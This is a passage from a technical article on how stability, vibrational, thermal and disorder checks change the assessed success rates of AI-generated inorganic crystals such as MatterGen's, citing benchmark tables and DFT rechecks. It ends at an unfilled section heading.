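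The remaining difference is relaxation. When Betala and colleagues relaxed the same crystals with UMA, one of the three potentials, the combined figure rose to 22.5 percent, almost exactly what Zeni and colleagues found. The agreement is partly luck, because the two groups still used different reference databases, matching programs and energy methods. But they don't seem to disagree much about how good the crystals are.

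The next table gives MatterGen's results for the same 2,500 crystals, scored in four ways. The last column counts stable and metastable successes together.

| Reference database | Relaxed first? | Stable (%) | S.U.N. (%) | S.U.N. with metastable crystals included (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeMat-Bulk | No | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15.9 |
| LeMat-Bulk | Yes | 4.5 | 0.8 | 22.5 |
| MP-20 | No | 4.5 | 3.7 | 30.1 |
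| MP-20 | Yes | 10.2 | 5.8 | 37.7 |

A developer could therefore report a stability rate anywhere from 0.1 to 37.7 percent for this batch without miscalculating. The relaxed rows use UMA alone and the others use the average of three potentials, but this makes little difference. With UMA alone and no relaxation, the first row would be 1.3, 0.1 and 14.3 percent.

Other models depend even more on relaxation. With energies calculated by UMA, 3 of ADiT's 2,500 crystals were stable as submitted and 441 were stable after relaxation. ADiT had evidently placed atoms close to good positions but not in them. Anyone using a model's proposals would relax them anyway, since this takes little computation with a learned potential, so the relaxed figures are the better guide to a model's practical value. They may slightly overstate stability, because Betala and colleagues calculated the energies of the reference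 crystals once in advance, and relaxing a candidate may lower its energy without lowering theirs.

### How real compounds score

Betala and colleagues also ran the benchmark on 2,500 crystals that the Materials Project marks as experimentally reported. Again without relaxation, only 2.2 percent came out as stable and 63.2 percent as metastable. About 3 percent failed the validity check, and the remaining 31 percent or so were more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull.

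The threshold of zero thus rejects about 98 percent of a sample of crystals that people have reported making, so MatterGen's 0.5 percent should be compared with the 2.2 percent that pass, not with 100 percent. A crystal already in the reference set can't normally lie below a hull built from that set. Its average over three potentials reaches zero only if all three put it exactly on the hull, so an error of 1 meV in one of them makes it fail. With UMA alone, 4.0 percent of the real compounds were stable as submitted and 10.7 percent after relaxation. With all three potentials and the smaller MP-20 hull, 18.6 percent were stable.

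Nearly a third of the real compounds miss the 0.1 eV window, and this is harder to explain. Based on the survey by Sun and colleagues, only about one known crystal in twenty should be more than 67 meV per atom above the hull. Relaxation raises the share of real compounds within 0.1 eV only from about 65 to 67 percent, and switching to the MP-20 hull raises it to 69 percent, so neither misplaced atoms nor extra competing phases can account for most of the failures. Some of the compounds may be high-pressure phases, but errors in the potentials are probably a large part of the cause. The real compounds averaged 0.18 eV per atom above the hull, with a standard deviation of 0.53 eV, so a few must have had implausibly high energies.

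Betala and colleagues found direct evidence that the potentials make errors near the threshold. They compared the potentials' predictions with DFT's using the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted stable crystals that are actually stable with the share of stable crystals that the potential identifies. A perfect score is 1. For crystals within 10 meV per atom of the hull, UMA scored 0.67 when they compared its energies with a DFT hull and 0.83 when they used UMA's own hull. The second method is much better, but it still misclassifies many crystals.

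Falling within the 0.1 eV window is also fairly weak evidence that a crystal is like the ones people make. About 65 percent of the real compounds are within it, but so are 30 percent of crystals drawn at random from Alexandria and 34 percent of those from OQMD, two databases that contain many hypothetical crystals. About 36 percent of MatterGen's crystals are within the window, which is close to the share for these databases.

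Even the validity check can wrongly reject materials. The widely used program SMACT accepts only 82.7 percent of the crystals in LeMat-Bulk, because its strict rules about charges work poorly for alloys and some rare-earth compounds. Betala and colleagues wrote looser rules that accept 94.3 percent. An S.U.N. rate from a paper that used SMACT may be too low for this reason alone.

### Comparison with older methods

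*Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) compared four generative models, including CDVAE and MatterGen, with two older computer methods for proposing new crystals. One, ion exchange, swaps the ions in known compounds, much as GNoME's substitutions did. The other, random enumeration, fills known structure types with combinations of elements whose charges balance.

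Ion exchange was better than the generative models at producing crystals that were both novel and stable, although many of its crystals closely resembled known compounds. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks and, with enough training data, at hitting a target band gap or bulk modulus. Ion exchange is the obvious place to start for someone who wants a variant of a familiar battery material, since a close relative of a known compound may be enough. Generative models are more useful when no known framework has the right property.

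Szymanski and Bartel then screened every method's output with learned potentials and property predictors and discarded the poor candidates. This step took little compute and substantially improved every method's success rate. Generating more crystals and filtering them may therefore achieve some of the gains reported for better generators.

Betala and colleagues added versions of both older methods to their benchmark. For ion exchange, they used 2,500 crystals from an earlier study, all of which DFT had placed on the hull. Compared with MP-20, 837 of these were stable, unique and novel, but compared with the larger LeMat-Bulk database, only one was. Most of the compounds are already in LeMat-Bulk, and its additional competing phases push many of them off the hull. The same method can therefore have the best score in the field or one close to zero, depending on how recent and complete the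 list of known crystals is.

Random enumeration produced 2,500 crystals, of which 94.5 percent were novel but only three were stable. Betala and colleagues conclude that the best generative models handle the trade-off between stability and novelty better than either older method, but their results support this only modestly. MatterGen had 397 stable or metastable successes and random enumeration had 355. After relaxation, random enumeration led by 675 to 563.

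However, the comparison favors the 2,500 enumerated crystals, because the program had already discarded any that another learned potential, CHGNet, did not place within 0.1 eV per atom of the Materials Project hull. MatterGen's batch had no energy filter. A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of computing and count the successes.

Passing one stability test is also a poor guide to passing another. Every enumerated crystal had passed the pre-filter at 0.1 eV with CHGNet, yet only 16 percent met the same threshold in the benchmark. Betala and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of competing phases in LeMat-Bulk. That can explain only part of the drop, because just 24 percent passed against the much smaller MP-20 hull. Differences between the potentials and the lack of relaxation probably account for much of the rest.

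### Four antiferromagnets from 110,000 crystals

A search for a particular property loses far more candidates than a general benchmark does. In an antiferromagnet, the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions and cancel out. The material has almost no magnetic field of its own and resists outside interference, which makes it attractive for computer memory. *Inverse Design of Novel Antiferromagnets Through Symmetry-aware Generation* (*npj Computational Materials*, 2026) describes a model for finding such materials. It extends CDVAE by first predicting a suitable set of symmetries and then generating a crystal with those symmetries.

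*AI Uses Crystal Symmetry to Find New Antiferromagnets for Spintronics* (Osama, 2026) describes a search that generated about 110,000 crystals and screened them down to 80 antiferromagnetic candidates with high symmetry. Calculations confirmed that four of these were stable against both decomposition and small displacements of their atoms.

This is one success per 27,500 crystals, or 0.004 percent, but that isn't a stability rate because the screening also removed crystals with too little symmetry or the wrong magnetic order, some of which may have been stable. The last step, from 80 candidates to four, is closer to a stability rate, at 5 percent, but it applies to a small group that the team had already selected for symmetry and magnetism.

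## Recomputing the energy and testing the structure's vibrations

Benchmarks judge thousands of crystals quickly, usually with learned potentials. Slower calculations can still rule out many false candidates before anyone buys starting powders. An, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis*, rechecked 894 crystals from the CAMD dataset. Automated search programs had proposed these crystals, and the dataset's developers reported in 2022 that all were new and lay within 1 meV per atom of the hull. Only 109 passed every test in the recheck.

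| Stage | Crystals left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as new and stable in 2022 | 894 | |
| Distinct, new and suitable for DFT | 603 | Rare-earth elements, duplicates, known crystals, overlapping atoms |
| Stable against a fuller set of competing phases | 298 | Too far above the hull |
| Dynamically stable | 166 | Unstable vibrations, or a change of structure in a simulation at high temperature |
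| Stable with a more accurate version of DFT | 109 | Too far above the new hull |
| Recommended for synthesis | 25 | Weaker stability, or elements whose compounds are poorly explored |

The drop from 894 to 603 crystals is weak evidence about stability. An and colleagues set aside 142 compounds containing rare-earth elements because DFT energies for these elements are unreliable, so those crystals remain untested. They also removed two crystals with overlapping atoms, 72 duplicates and 75 crystals that were already in the Materials Project, including silicon and table salt. The 2022 list had table salt twice, each time with a lower symmetry than the real crystal, probably because the calculated atoms were slightly off their ideal positions.

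### Competing phases missing from the hull

For each of the 603 crystals, An and colleagues built a new hull from the Materials Project's October 2022 release and the CAMD crystals. Of the 603, 298 (49 percent) still lay within 1 meV per atom of the new hull. The others were up to 164 meV per atom above it, mainly because the new hull included more competing phases.

One of the rejected crystals was a vanadium bromide, VBr5. The Materials Project listed two stable vanadium bromides, VBr2 and VBr3, and VBr5 is stable when compared only with these. But CAMD also contained VBr4 and a second arrangement of VBr3, and adding both to the hull puts VBr5 above it by 29 meV per atom. The second VBr3 is also 122 meV per atom lower in energy than the Materials Project's version.

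Even 298 is probably too high, because databases have grown a lot since October 2022. However, 1 meV per atom is a strict limit. Chemists have made many crystals that lie further above the hull, so some of the 305 rejected crystals may still be possible to make.

### The limits of the PBE functional

DFT is exact in principle, but physicists have no usable exact formula for the part of the energy that comes from the way electrons avoid one another, so every calculation uses an approximate formula, called a functional. The most common one for solids is PBE, from 1996, which uses the density of electrons at each point and how steeply that density changes. SCAN, from 2015, also uses the electrons' kinetic energy, which helps it distinguish between kinds of chemical bond. A later version, r2SCAN, is numerically easier to work with.

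SCAN takes more computing time than PBE, so An and colleagues applied it only to the 166 crystals that had passed the other tests. With SCAN, 57 of these were no longer stable. One was a nickel chloride, NiCl3, which is on the hull with PBE but 109 meV per atom above it with SCAN. Experiments support SCAN here, since NiCl2 is the only stable nickel chloride that chemists have observed. SCAN also did better on barium iodide, BaI2. The arrangement of atoms found in nature is 14 meV per atom lower in energy than a hypothetical one with SCAN, but 9 meV per atom higher with PBE.

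SCAN is less reliable than two well-chosen examples suggest. It roughly halves PBE's error in formation energies, but stability depends on energy differences between competing solids, where part of PBE's error cancels. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, cites a comparison with experiment across 646 decomposition reactions. The average error was 70 meV per atom for PBE and 59 for SCAN. Both errors are far larger than a 1 meV threshold.

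GNoME's developers ran a much larger recalculation, using r2SCAN on 139,541 of their crystals, and published the results. From these results, Aduru counted 13.0 percent as no longer stable against the Materials Project hull and 25.8 percent against the fullest set of competing phases, although that second hull may mix energies from the two functionals. The developers did not choose the crystals at random, so these shares may not hold for the whole database.

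These averages combine very different kinds of compound. Among crystals with four elements, only 4.0 percent of those made entirely of metals, excluding lanthanides and the metals from scandium to zinc, changed. The share was 30.7 percent for oxides that contained a metal from scandium to zinc but no lanthanide, and 42.8 percent for all crystals containing iron.

Aduru points out that the disagreement between SCAN and PBE on 43 percent of the iron compounds does not show which functional is right. There are reasons to doubt SCAN for iron, since functionals of its type exaggerate magnetism in many metals. For the iron carbide Fe3C, SCAN gives a magnetic moment of 6.87 units per formula, PBE gives 5.75 and the measured value is 5.3. If SCAN also makes metallic iron too low in energy, any compound that could decompose into iron will look less stable than it is.

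The pattern across compounds fits this explanation. In borides, carbides and silicides, 54 percent of crystals with iron changed, against 13 percent of those without it. In oxides, where magnetism depends less on electrons that move through the whole crystal, the shares were 24 and 19 percent. But for iron in oxides, the PBE calculations also include an extra energy term, called a Hubbard U, that keeps iron's electrons from spreading out too much. This term may account for some of the difference between oxides and the other compounds. Aduru did not test the magnetic explanation.

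Someone with limited computing time can use these patterns to decide which crystals to recheck. Aduru simulated recalculating only a fifth of them. Choosing the crystals closest to the hull found 40.4 percent of all the disagreements, and also considering composition raised this to 45.8 percent. Closeness to the hull therefore matters most, and it can be looked up without new calculations.

PBE can also make real compounds look unstable. *A Map of the Zintl AM2Pn2 Compounds* (2025) describes a series of compounds of manganese with antimony or bismuth that chemists had already made. PBE calculations did not find them stable, but r2SCAN calculations did. The recheck of CAMD could not find errors of this kind, because An and colleagues used SCAN only on crystals that were stable with PBE.

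### Errors in the energy of a competitor

A proposed crystal can look stable because the calculation gives a competing phase the wrong energy. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that tried to make 57 compounds calculated to be on or very near the hull. The paper attributes three of the lab's failures to errors in the calculations.

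One of the three was La5Mn5O16. Every attempt to make it produced LaMnO3 instead. Chemists have long known how to make LaMnO3, yet DFT places it 120 meV per atom above the hull. The two compounds have lanthanum and manganese in the same ratio, and La5Mn5O16 has slightly more oxygen, so it could decompose like this:

La5Mn5O16 → 5 LaMnO3 + ½ O2

Correcting LaMnO3's energy by 120 meV per atom would lower the energy of the products by about 115 meV per atom, since 25 of the 26 atoms in La5Mn5O16 end up in LaMnO3. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that La5Mn5O16 would then lie above the hull. They suggest several possible reasons for the error: the arrangement of oxygen atoms around each manganese atom is strongly distorted, real samples often deviate from the exact formula, and lanthanum has f electron states, which DFT handles poorly.

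Because of this error, LaMnO3 would fail the usual filter, which allows up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, so a model that proposed it as a new material would get no credit.

The problem with YbMoO4 was different and came from a pseudopotential, a simplified stand-in for an atom's nucleus and inner electrons that DFT programs use to save time. The Materials Project's pseudopotential for ytterbium made the well-known oxide Yb2O3, YbMoO4's main competitor, look much less stable than it is. As a result, YbMoO4 appeared to be on the hull, but Szymanski and colleagues think it probably isn't. They suspect a similar problem with the third compound, BaGdCrFeO6, which contains the lanthanide gadolinium.

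Recalculating the candidate alone would miss both errors, because they are in the calculations for LaMnO3 and Yb2O3. A better check is whether the calculation finds the known compounds of the same elements stable. If it puts a compound that chemists routinely make 120 meV per atom above the hull, the hull around that compound is unreliable.

### Learned potentials near the threshold

A learned potential adds its own errors to those of PBE. Suppose that its errors in energy above the hull follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of about 20 meV per atom. A crystal that is really 10 meV per atom above the hull will appear stable about 31 percent of the time, while one that is 100 meV per atom above it will almost never appear stable.

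The effect is worse when stable crystals are rare. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates are stable, and the potential wrongly accepts 5 percent of the other 9,900, it accepts 495 unstable crystals and at most 100 stable ones, so at least 83 percent of the accepted crystals are unstable. This can happen even when every individual error is small and the potential's average error across all 10,000 crystals is very low.

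*How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026), a benchmark of general-purpose learned potentials on metals, reports that a potential with a low average energy error can still place the wrong phases on the hull. Betala and colleagues note that shifts of a few tens of meV per atom can change a crystal from stable to unstable. Averaging several potentials helps only partly, because the average can still deviate systematically from DFT near the threshold. For a short list of candidates, the solution is to calculate the crystals and all their competitors with DFT, as An and colleagues did. They used a learned potential only for the vibration tests, which need many more calculations for each crystal.

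### Vibrations and imaginary frequencies

Relaxation stops wherever the forces on the atoms reach zero, even if that balance is unstable. Researchers therefore calculate how a crystal vibrates to find out whether it is dynamically stable.

The simplest case is one atom of mass m that can move along a line. If it behaves as though it were attached to a spring of stiffness k, its frequency ω is given by

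ω² = k / m

A stiffer spring makes the atom vibrate faster, and a heavier atom vibrates more slowly. The stiffness k is the curvature of the energy, or how sharply the energy rises as the atom moves away from its resting place. If the energy falls instead, k and ω² are negative, so the frequency ω is imaginary (the square root of a negative number). Instead of vibrating, an atom displaced slightly accelerates away from its resting place until it reaches a new position and the original structure has collapsed.

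Suppose an atom's energy is E = x⁴ − 2x², where x is its distance from the centre of a cage of other atoms. At x = 0 there is no force, so a relaxation that starts there stops at once. The curvature there is −4, so the vibration frequency is imaginary. The energy is lowest at x = 1 and x = −1, where the curvature is 8 and the atom can vibrate normally. Barium titanate behaves similarly. Its cubic form, with titanium at the centre of the cell, exists only above roughly 120 °C. Below that temperature the titanium atoms move off centre.

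In a crystal the atoms pull on one another, so they vibrate in collective patterns called phonons. A program moves atoms by about a thousandth of a nanometre, calculates the forces on all the others and works out a stiffness for each pair. It combines the stiffnesses with the atoms' masses to get the frequency of every pattern. A cell with ten atoms has 30 patterns at each wavelength and direction, and a single imaginary frequency among them means the crystal can lower its energy by distorting. By convention, programs print imaginary frequencies as negative numbers.

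An and colleagues found no significant imaginary frequencies in 187 of their 298 crystals. The imaginary frequencies in the other 111 also cast doubt on the hull. A crystal that can lower its energy by distorting has a lower-energy version with the same formula and nearly the same structure, which the hull comparison left out.

Pallikara, Kayastha and colleagues (2022), in *The Physical Significance of Imaginary Phonon Modes in Crystals*, recommend shifting the atoms along an unstable vibration to find a lower-energy structure, which may be a perfectly good crystal with less symmetry. They also stress that the frequency of such a vibration depends strongly on temperature. A well-known example is the high-temperature form of titanium, which has imaginary frequencies when calculated for low temperatures but is stabilized by the large movements of its atoms when hot, according to Togo and Tanaka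 (2015) in *First principles phonon calculations in materials science*.

### PhononBench

S.U.N. rates normally leave out vibrations, because calculating them with DFT for thousands of crystals takes too much computing time. In *PhononBench*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the calculation feasible by using the learned potential MatterSim. They generated 247,437 crystals with seven models, removed those that matched the models' training data, repaired or discarded faulty files and relaxed the rest. They then calculated phonons for 133,838 crystals.

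Numerical noise can produce tiny negative frequencies even in a stable crystal, so a benchmark needs a tolerance threshold. Han and colleagues mainly use −0.1 terahertz (one terahertz is a trillion vibrations per second). The table shows the percentage of successfully relaxed crystals that were dynamically stable at this threshold, a stricter one and a looser one. MP-20 is the small training set from the earlier comparisons, and Alex20 is larger.

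| Model | Training data | Stable at −0.001 THz (%) | Stable at −0.1 THz (%) | Stable at −1 THz (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrystaLLM (small language model, no prompt) | MP-20 | 3.0 | 14.4 | 58.6 |
| CrystalFormer | MP-20 | 11.6 | 15.5 | 30.6 |
| LLaMA2-70B (large language model) | MP-20 | 21.7 | 32.5 | 57.8 |
| CrystalFlow | MP-20 | 16.8 | 40.1 | 82.6 |
| InvDesFlow-AL | MP-20 | 27.0 | 43.8 | 80.4 |
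| DiffCSP | MP-20 | 27.2 | 43.9 | 80.3 |
| MatterGen | MP-20 | 24.6 | 45.1 | 79.2 |
| CrystalFormer | Alex20 | 34.4 | 45.4 | 72.3 |
| InvDesFlow-AL | Alex20 | 31.2 | 52.7 | 87.8 |
| MatterGen | Alex20 | 41.0 | 57.9 | 88.2 |

At the main threshold, no model trained on MP-20 produced mostly dynamically stable crystals. On average, about 32 percent were stable. MatterGen, DiffCSP and InvDesFlow-AL performed almost equally well, with MatterGen slightly ahead at −0.1 terahertz but behind the other two at −0.001. More training data made a bigger difference, raising MatterGen's rate from 45 to 58 percent.

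The rates also leave out crystals that failed earlier. The small CrystaLLM model generated 16,000 crystals, but only 1,951 were valid and could be relaxed. Of these, 58 were stable at the strict threshold, which is 3 percent of the relaxed crystals but less than 0.4 percent of all 16,000.

Steering a model towards a property lowered the share of dynamically stable crystals. When Han and colleagues asked MatterGen for crystals with a band gap of 0.5 eV, 41.0 percent were dynamically stable, compared with 19.4 percent for a gap of 4.5 eV. Instability was also more common in crystals with more elements and in those whose atoms had few neighbours to hold them in place. About 84 percent of crystals were unstable when each atom had one or two neighbours on average, compared with 38 percent when it had nine or more.

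The energy and vibration tests seem to overlap only partly. Of the crystals with a positive formation energy, which should break down into their elements, 67 percent were dynamically unstable, compared with 53 percent of those with a negative formation energy. Formation energy is a weak measure of stability, so dynamic stability could be more closely linked to energy above the hull.

PhononBench may be too strict because its relaxation preserved each crystal's symmetry, so an atom at the centre of a cage stayed there even if it would have been more stable off centre. Shifting the atoms along the unstable vibration and relaxing them again would probably make some of the failed crystals stable.

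The benchmark is also too lenient in one respect, because MatterSim passes many unstable crystals. In a test on 9,958 materials with known DFT phonons, it correctly identified 95 percent of the stable ones but wrongly passed 25 percent of the unstable ones. If those error rates apply to MatterGen's crystals, a measured rate of 45 percent means that only about 29 percent are really stable. Out of 100 crystals, 28 of the 29 stable ones would pass, along with about 18 of the 71 unstable ones. Han and colleagues also ran DFT on 120 generated crystals. They report that MatterSim wrongly passed about 26 percent of the unstable ones, but the overall accuracy they give for the same test implies about 14 percent. With the lower figure, MatterGen's real rate would be about 38 percent.

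An and colleagues used a different potential, MACE-MP-0, which wrongly passed 27 percent of the unstable materials in the larger test. By the same reasoning, roughly 38 of the 187 crystals that passed their vibration test would fail it with DFT. DFT is not a perfect reference either. The larger test used phonons calculated with PBE, and when researchers recalculated them with PBEsol, a closely related functional, 24 percent of the crystals that were unstable with PBE came out stable.

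### What temperature adds

The hull and the phonon test both describe a crystal at absolute zero. At any other temperature, the stable solid is the one with the lowest Gibbs free energy,

G = H − TS

where T is the temperature. H, the enthalpy, is the energy plus pressure times volume, and at ordinary pressure that second term adds only about a hundredth of a meV per atom. S is the entropy, which measures how many ways the atoms and electrons can arrange themselves and move. The higher the temperature, the more entropy counts.

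Benítez, López and Cazorla (2026), in *Thermodynamics-Informed Machine Learning for Energy Materials Discovery*, list the main sources of entropy as vibrations, the mixing of elements on shared sites, excited electrons and fluctuating magnetic moments. Researchers can estimate the vibrational part from the phonons. Each pattern of frequency ω contributes

F = ħω/2 + kT ln(1 − e^(−ħω/kT))

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and k is now Boltzmann's constant. At furnace temperatures, this comes close to kT ln(ħω/kT), so slower vibrations give a lower free energy. Suppose that every vibration in a crystal is 10 percent slower than in the phases it could decompose into. With three patterns per atom, the crystal gains about 8 meV per atom at room temperature and 27 meV per atom at 1,000 kelvin (727 °C). A crystal 20 meV above the hull at absolute zero would then be stable in the furnace. If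 its vibrations were faster by the same amount, heating would make it less stable.

Redrawing the hull for 1,000 kelvin therefore requires the free energies of the candidate and every competing phase. *Universal Thermodynamic Interatomic Potentials for Crystalline Materials* (2026) notes that stability depends on small differences between these free energies, and that vibrations alone can move the boundary between two phases as much as the mixing of elements can. Gases have far more entropy than solids, so heating favours any decomposition that releases a gas, such as NiCl3 breaking down into NiCl2 and chlorine.

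The vibrational formula has no meaningful value when the frequency ω is imaginary, so it fails for crystals that need heat to be stable. Benítez and colleagues give the example of halide perovskites, a family of compounds that includes promising solar-cell materials. Their cubic form is dynamically unstable at absolute zero, yet experimenters observe it at room temperature. Screening by energy or phonons at absolute zero will probably reject this form, however accurate the calculation is.

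Molecular dynamics avoids this problem by simulating the atoms' movements step by step, using the forces at each moment. An and colleagues simulated each of their 298 crystals for one nanosecond, mostly at 1,000 kelvin, or at 500 if the crystal melted. They looked for sudden changes in each crystal's energy and in the distances between its atoms. MgTePd kept its structure throughout. ReBr4 kept its structure for about a third of a nanosecond, then changed to a lower-energy arrangement. SiI4 kept switching between several arrangements.

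In all, 252 crystals kept their structure in the simulation, compared with 187 that passed the phonon test. The two tests disagreed on more than a third of the crystals:

| | Kept its structure when simulated hot | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|
| No imaginary frequencies | 166 | 21 |
| Imaginary frequencies | 86 | 25 |

An and colleagues kept only the 166 that passed both tests. This is a sensible way to choose the safest candidates, but it probably discards some real materials among the 86 that have imaginary frequencies yet hold together when hot. The cubic halide perovskites would be in that group. Others among the 86 may have had too little time to collapse.

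An hour in a furnace lasts 3.6 trillion times longer than the simulated nanosecond, and many solids transform slowly. The simulation also kept the size and shape of the cell fixed, which can prevent changes that need the cell to stretch or shear. Its forces came from MACE-MP-0, a general-purpose potential. Benítez and colleagues warn that such potentials are trained mostly on relaxed crystals at absolute zero, so they may be inaccurate when atoms move far from their usual positions, as they do at 1,000 kelvin. Surviving the simulation is therefore only weak evidence that a crystal is stable, though a change during it is still a reason for doubt.

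None of the steps in the recheck calculated a free energy. The two energy tests compared crystals at absolute zero. The simulation tested only whether each crystal kept its structure, not whether another mixture of compounds would have been more stable at the simulated temperature.

### Choosing 25 crystals to make

To choose among the 109 remaining crystals, An and colleagues gave each a score from 0 to 1. Half of the score depends on the crystal's decomposition energy, which is more negative the further the crystal's energy lies below that of competing phases. The other half depends on how many other compounds of the same elements are already known. If chemists have explored a set of elements thoroughly, a later discovery is less likely to push the candidate off the hull. They recommend synthesizing the 25 crystals that scored above 0.80.

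Counting known compounds is a reasonable way to address the problem that VBr5 illustrates, but the score treats thorough exploration only as a point in the candidate's favour. If chemists have studied a set of elements for decades and never reported a particular compound, that is also weak evidence that the compound is hard to make.

The decomposition energies in the score come from PBE, even though SCAN had just reversed PBE's result for 57 of the 166 crystals. An and colleagues justify this by citing earlier work in which the two functionals gave comparable decomposition energies. That may be true on average, but the two can differ widely for a single compound, as they do for NiCl3.

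An and colleagues call the result a synthesizability score, but they did not calibrate it against records of successful and failed syntheses. A score of 0.80 shows where a crystal ranks among these 109, not that it has an 80 percent chance of being made successfully. They do not report trying to make any of the 25.

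## Checking whether the compound is already known

A proposed crystal can pass every energy and vibration test because it is a compound that chemists made decades ago. Some known compounds, like the table salt in the CAMD dataset, are easy to find in the Materials Project. Others are harder to find because their descriptions in the proposal and the database differ. The proposal may put each element on its own site when the elements share sites in the real crystal, or it may use a different unit cell. The proposal may also be a known structure with one element replaced by a chemically similar one.

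### Elements that share a site

Sodium chloride and potassium chloride have the same structure and can form a solid solution, Na1−xKxCl, where x ranges from 0 to 1. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this mixture to explain compositional disorder. Crystallographers describe the mixture with the small cell of table salt and record the metal site as, for example, half sodium and half potassium. This description fits the X-ray data because the mixture's diffraction pattern looks like that of pure sodium chloride with slightly shifted peaks.

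Databases of computed crystals replace the mixture of sodium and potassium with an ordered version, usually in a larger cell, with sodium on some metal sites and potassium on the rest. A generative model trained on such entries learns to propose more ordered crystals. Because the disordered crystal in the ICSD has a smaller cell and higher symmetry, a program that searches there for the ordered proposal finds no match and counts it as new.

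Disorder is common in real materials. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) counted 102,637 disordered crystals among 219,719 ICSD entries, or 47 percent. In 73 percent of the disordered entries, different elements share a site. In 46 percent, one element only partly fills a site or splits between several positions, and some entries have both kinds of disorder. Sharing is most common between similar elements, such as the rare earths. Positive and negative ions almost never share a site, because that would upset the local balance of charge. Disorder is also more common in crystals with more elements, and many AI proposals have four or more.

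### Why heat favours mixing

Two elements can be distributed at random over a set of sites in a huge number of ways, while a perfectly ordered arrangement allows essentially one. The random crystal therefore has more entropy. For a completely random mixture of A and B, Peng and Zhong (2026), in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, give a formula that comes to

S = −k (x ln x + y ln y)

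per site, where x and y are the fractions of A and B, and k is Boltzmann's constant. Mixing lowers the free energy by T × S. The table shows this amount for an oxide of the form AO2, where the metals mix on one site in every three.

| Ratio of the two metals | At 300 K (meV per mixed site) | At 1,273 K (meV per mixed site) | At 1,273 K (meV per atom in AO2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 18 | 76 | 25 |
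| 1:2 | 16 | 70 | 23 |
| 1:3 | 15 | 62 | 21 |
| 1:9 | 8 | 36 | 12 |

An ordered crystal is the stable form only if its energy is lower than the disordered crystal's by more than these amounts. Suppose that ordering two metals in equal amounts lowers the energy of an AO2 oxide by 15 meV per atom, or 45 meV per mixed site. The entropy of mixing offsets this at about 750 K (480 °C), so a furnace at 1,000 °C will produce the disordered crystal, even though a correct calculation at absolute zero gives the ordered one a lower energy. Below 480 °C the ordered crystal is stable again, but by then the atoms may move too slowly to rearrange.

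The elements most likely to share a site are chemically similar, so ordering them usually lowers the energy only slightly, and 25 meV per atom is enough to overturn many predicted orderings. The disordered crystal is in effect a competing phase that is missing from the hull.

Heat can also mix elements that tend to separate at lower temperatures. Peng and Zhong describe a simple model in which random mixing raises the energy by Ω × x × y per site, where x and y are the fractions of the two elements. If Ω is 0.2 eV, the increase for a 1:1 mixture is 50 meV per site. At room temperature this is more than the 18 meV from entropy, so the crystal could lower its free energy by splitting into two compounds. At 1,273 K entropy contributes 76 meV and the elements mix. A filter that uses energies at absolute zero would mark this mixture as unstable, although a chemist could make it in a furnace and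 keep it by cooling it quickly.

The entropy formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that every arrangement has the same energy. In real crystals, some pairs of neighbouring atoms have lower energy than others, so some local order remains even when the crystal looks random on average. Many crystals are also only partly ordered. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the synthesis of YAl3Cu2, in which aluminium and copper mostly took their predicted sites. After a week at 1,000 °C, the compound's order measured 0.7 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is the predicted order.

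They also made Hf2MoIr, which was predicted to have molybdenum and iridium on separate sites. In the sample the two metals shared sites, even after a week at 1,000 °C. The disordered form may be the stable one at that temperature, or a week may have been too short for the atoms to move to separate sites.

### How many predicted crystals are likely to be disordered

Jakob and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate from a formula alone whether different elements will share a site. They used 118,684 ICSD entries measured at room temperature and normal pressure, of which 35 percent were disordered, and left out crystals with partly empty sites. The network classified 90 percent of the test entries correctly, compared with 75 percent for a simpler method based on how often each pair of elements shares a site and 65 percent for calling every crystal ordered.

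They then applied the network to computed databases. It classified 39 to 47 percent of Materials Project compositions without an ICSD match as disordered, and 80 to 84 percent of GNoME's. The lower figure in each range comes from a stricter cut-off, which wrongly classified just under 5 percent of the ordered crystals in the ICSD test as disordered.

The network's accuracy on AI proposals is probably below 90 percent. Jakob and colleagues divided the ICSD entries at random, and many compositions have several entries, so some test compositions probably also appeared in the training set. Some ICSD formulas are also easy to classify, such as Mg0.9Fe0.1O, which is almost certainly disordered, whereas an ordered proposal always has small whole-number ratios. GNoME's compositions also differ from most in the ICSD, and Jakob and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimate uncertain. But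 false alarms would have to be many times more common for GNoME than for the ICSD to account for most of the 80 percent.

Smaller checks gave similar results. The network flagged 16 of 23 A-Lab products that chemists already knew in a disordered form, and 9 of the 10 GNoME crystals that the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri had concluded were probably artificially ordered. These cases show that the network catches most disorder, but not how often it raises false alarms.

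Di Gianluca and colleagues provide a better test, because they tried to make both compounds that the network classed as ordered and ones it classed as disordered. They chose 34 three-element compounds on or near the hull in the Materials Project, OQMD or Alexandria and melted the elements together with an electric arc. The network gave 14 of the compounds a better than even chance of disorder. None of these 14 was shown to form as predicted. Nine appeared to form disordered versions of the predicted structure, but for three of them the X-ray data fit the ordered version equally well, so those three may have formed as predicted. Of the other 20 compounds, eight formed an ordered crystal, either the predicted one or another arrangement of the same formula.

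Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three criteria together mostly separated the successes from the failures: a disorder probability below 0.2, an energy below the OQMD hull, and no imaginary vibration frequencies. Eight of the 11 compounds that met all three formed, and none of the other 23 did. These checks need no new DFT calculations, but the criteria came from the same 34 results that they explain. They will probably do less well on a new set of compounds, especially ones that are not mostly metallic.

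### Generating disordered crystals directly

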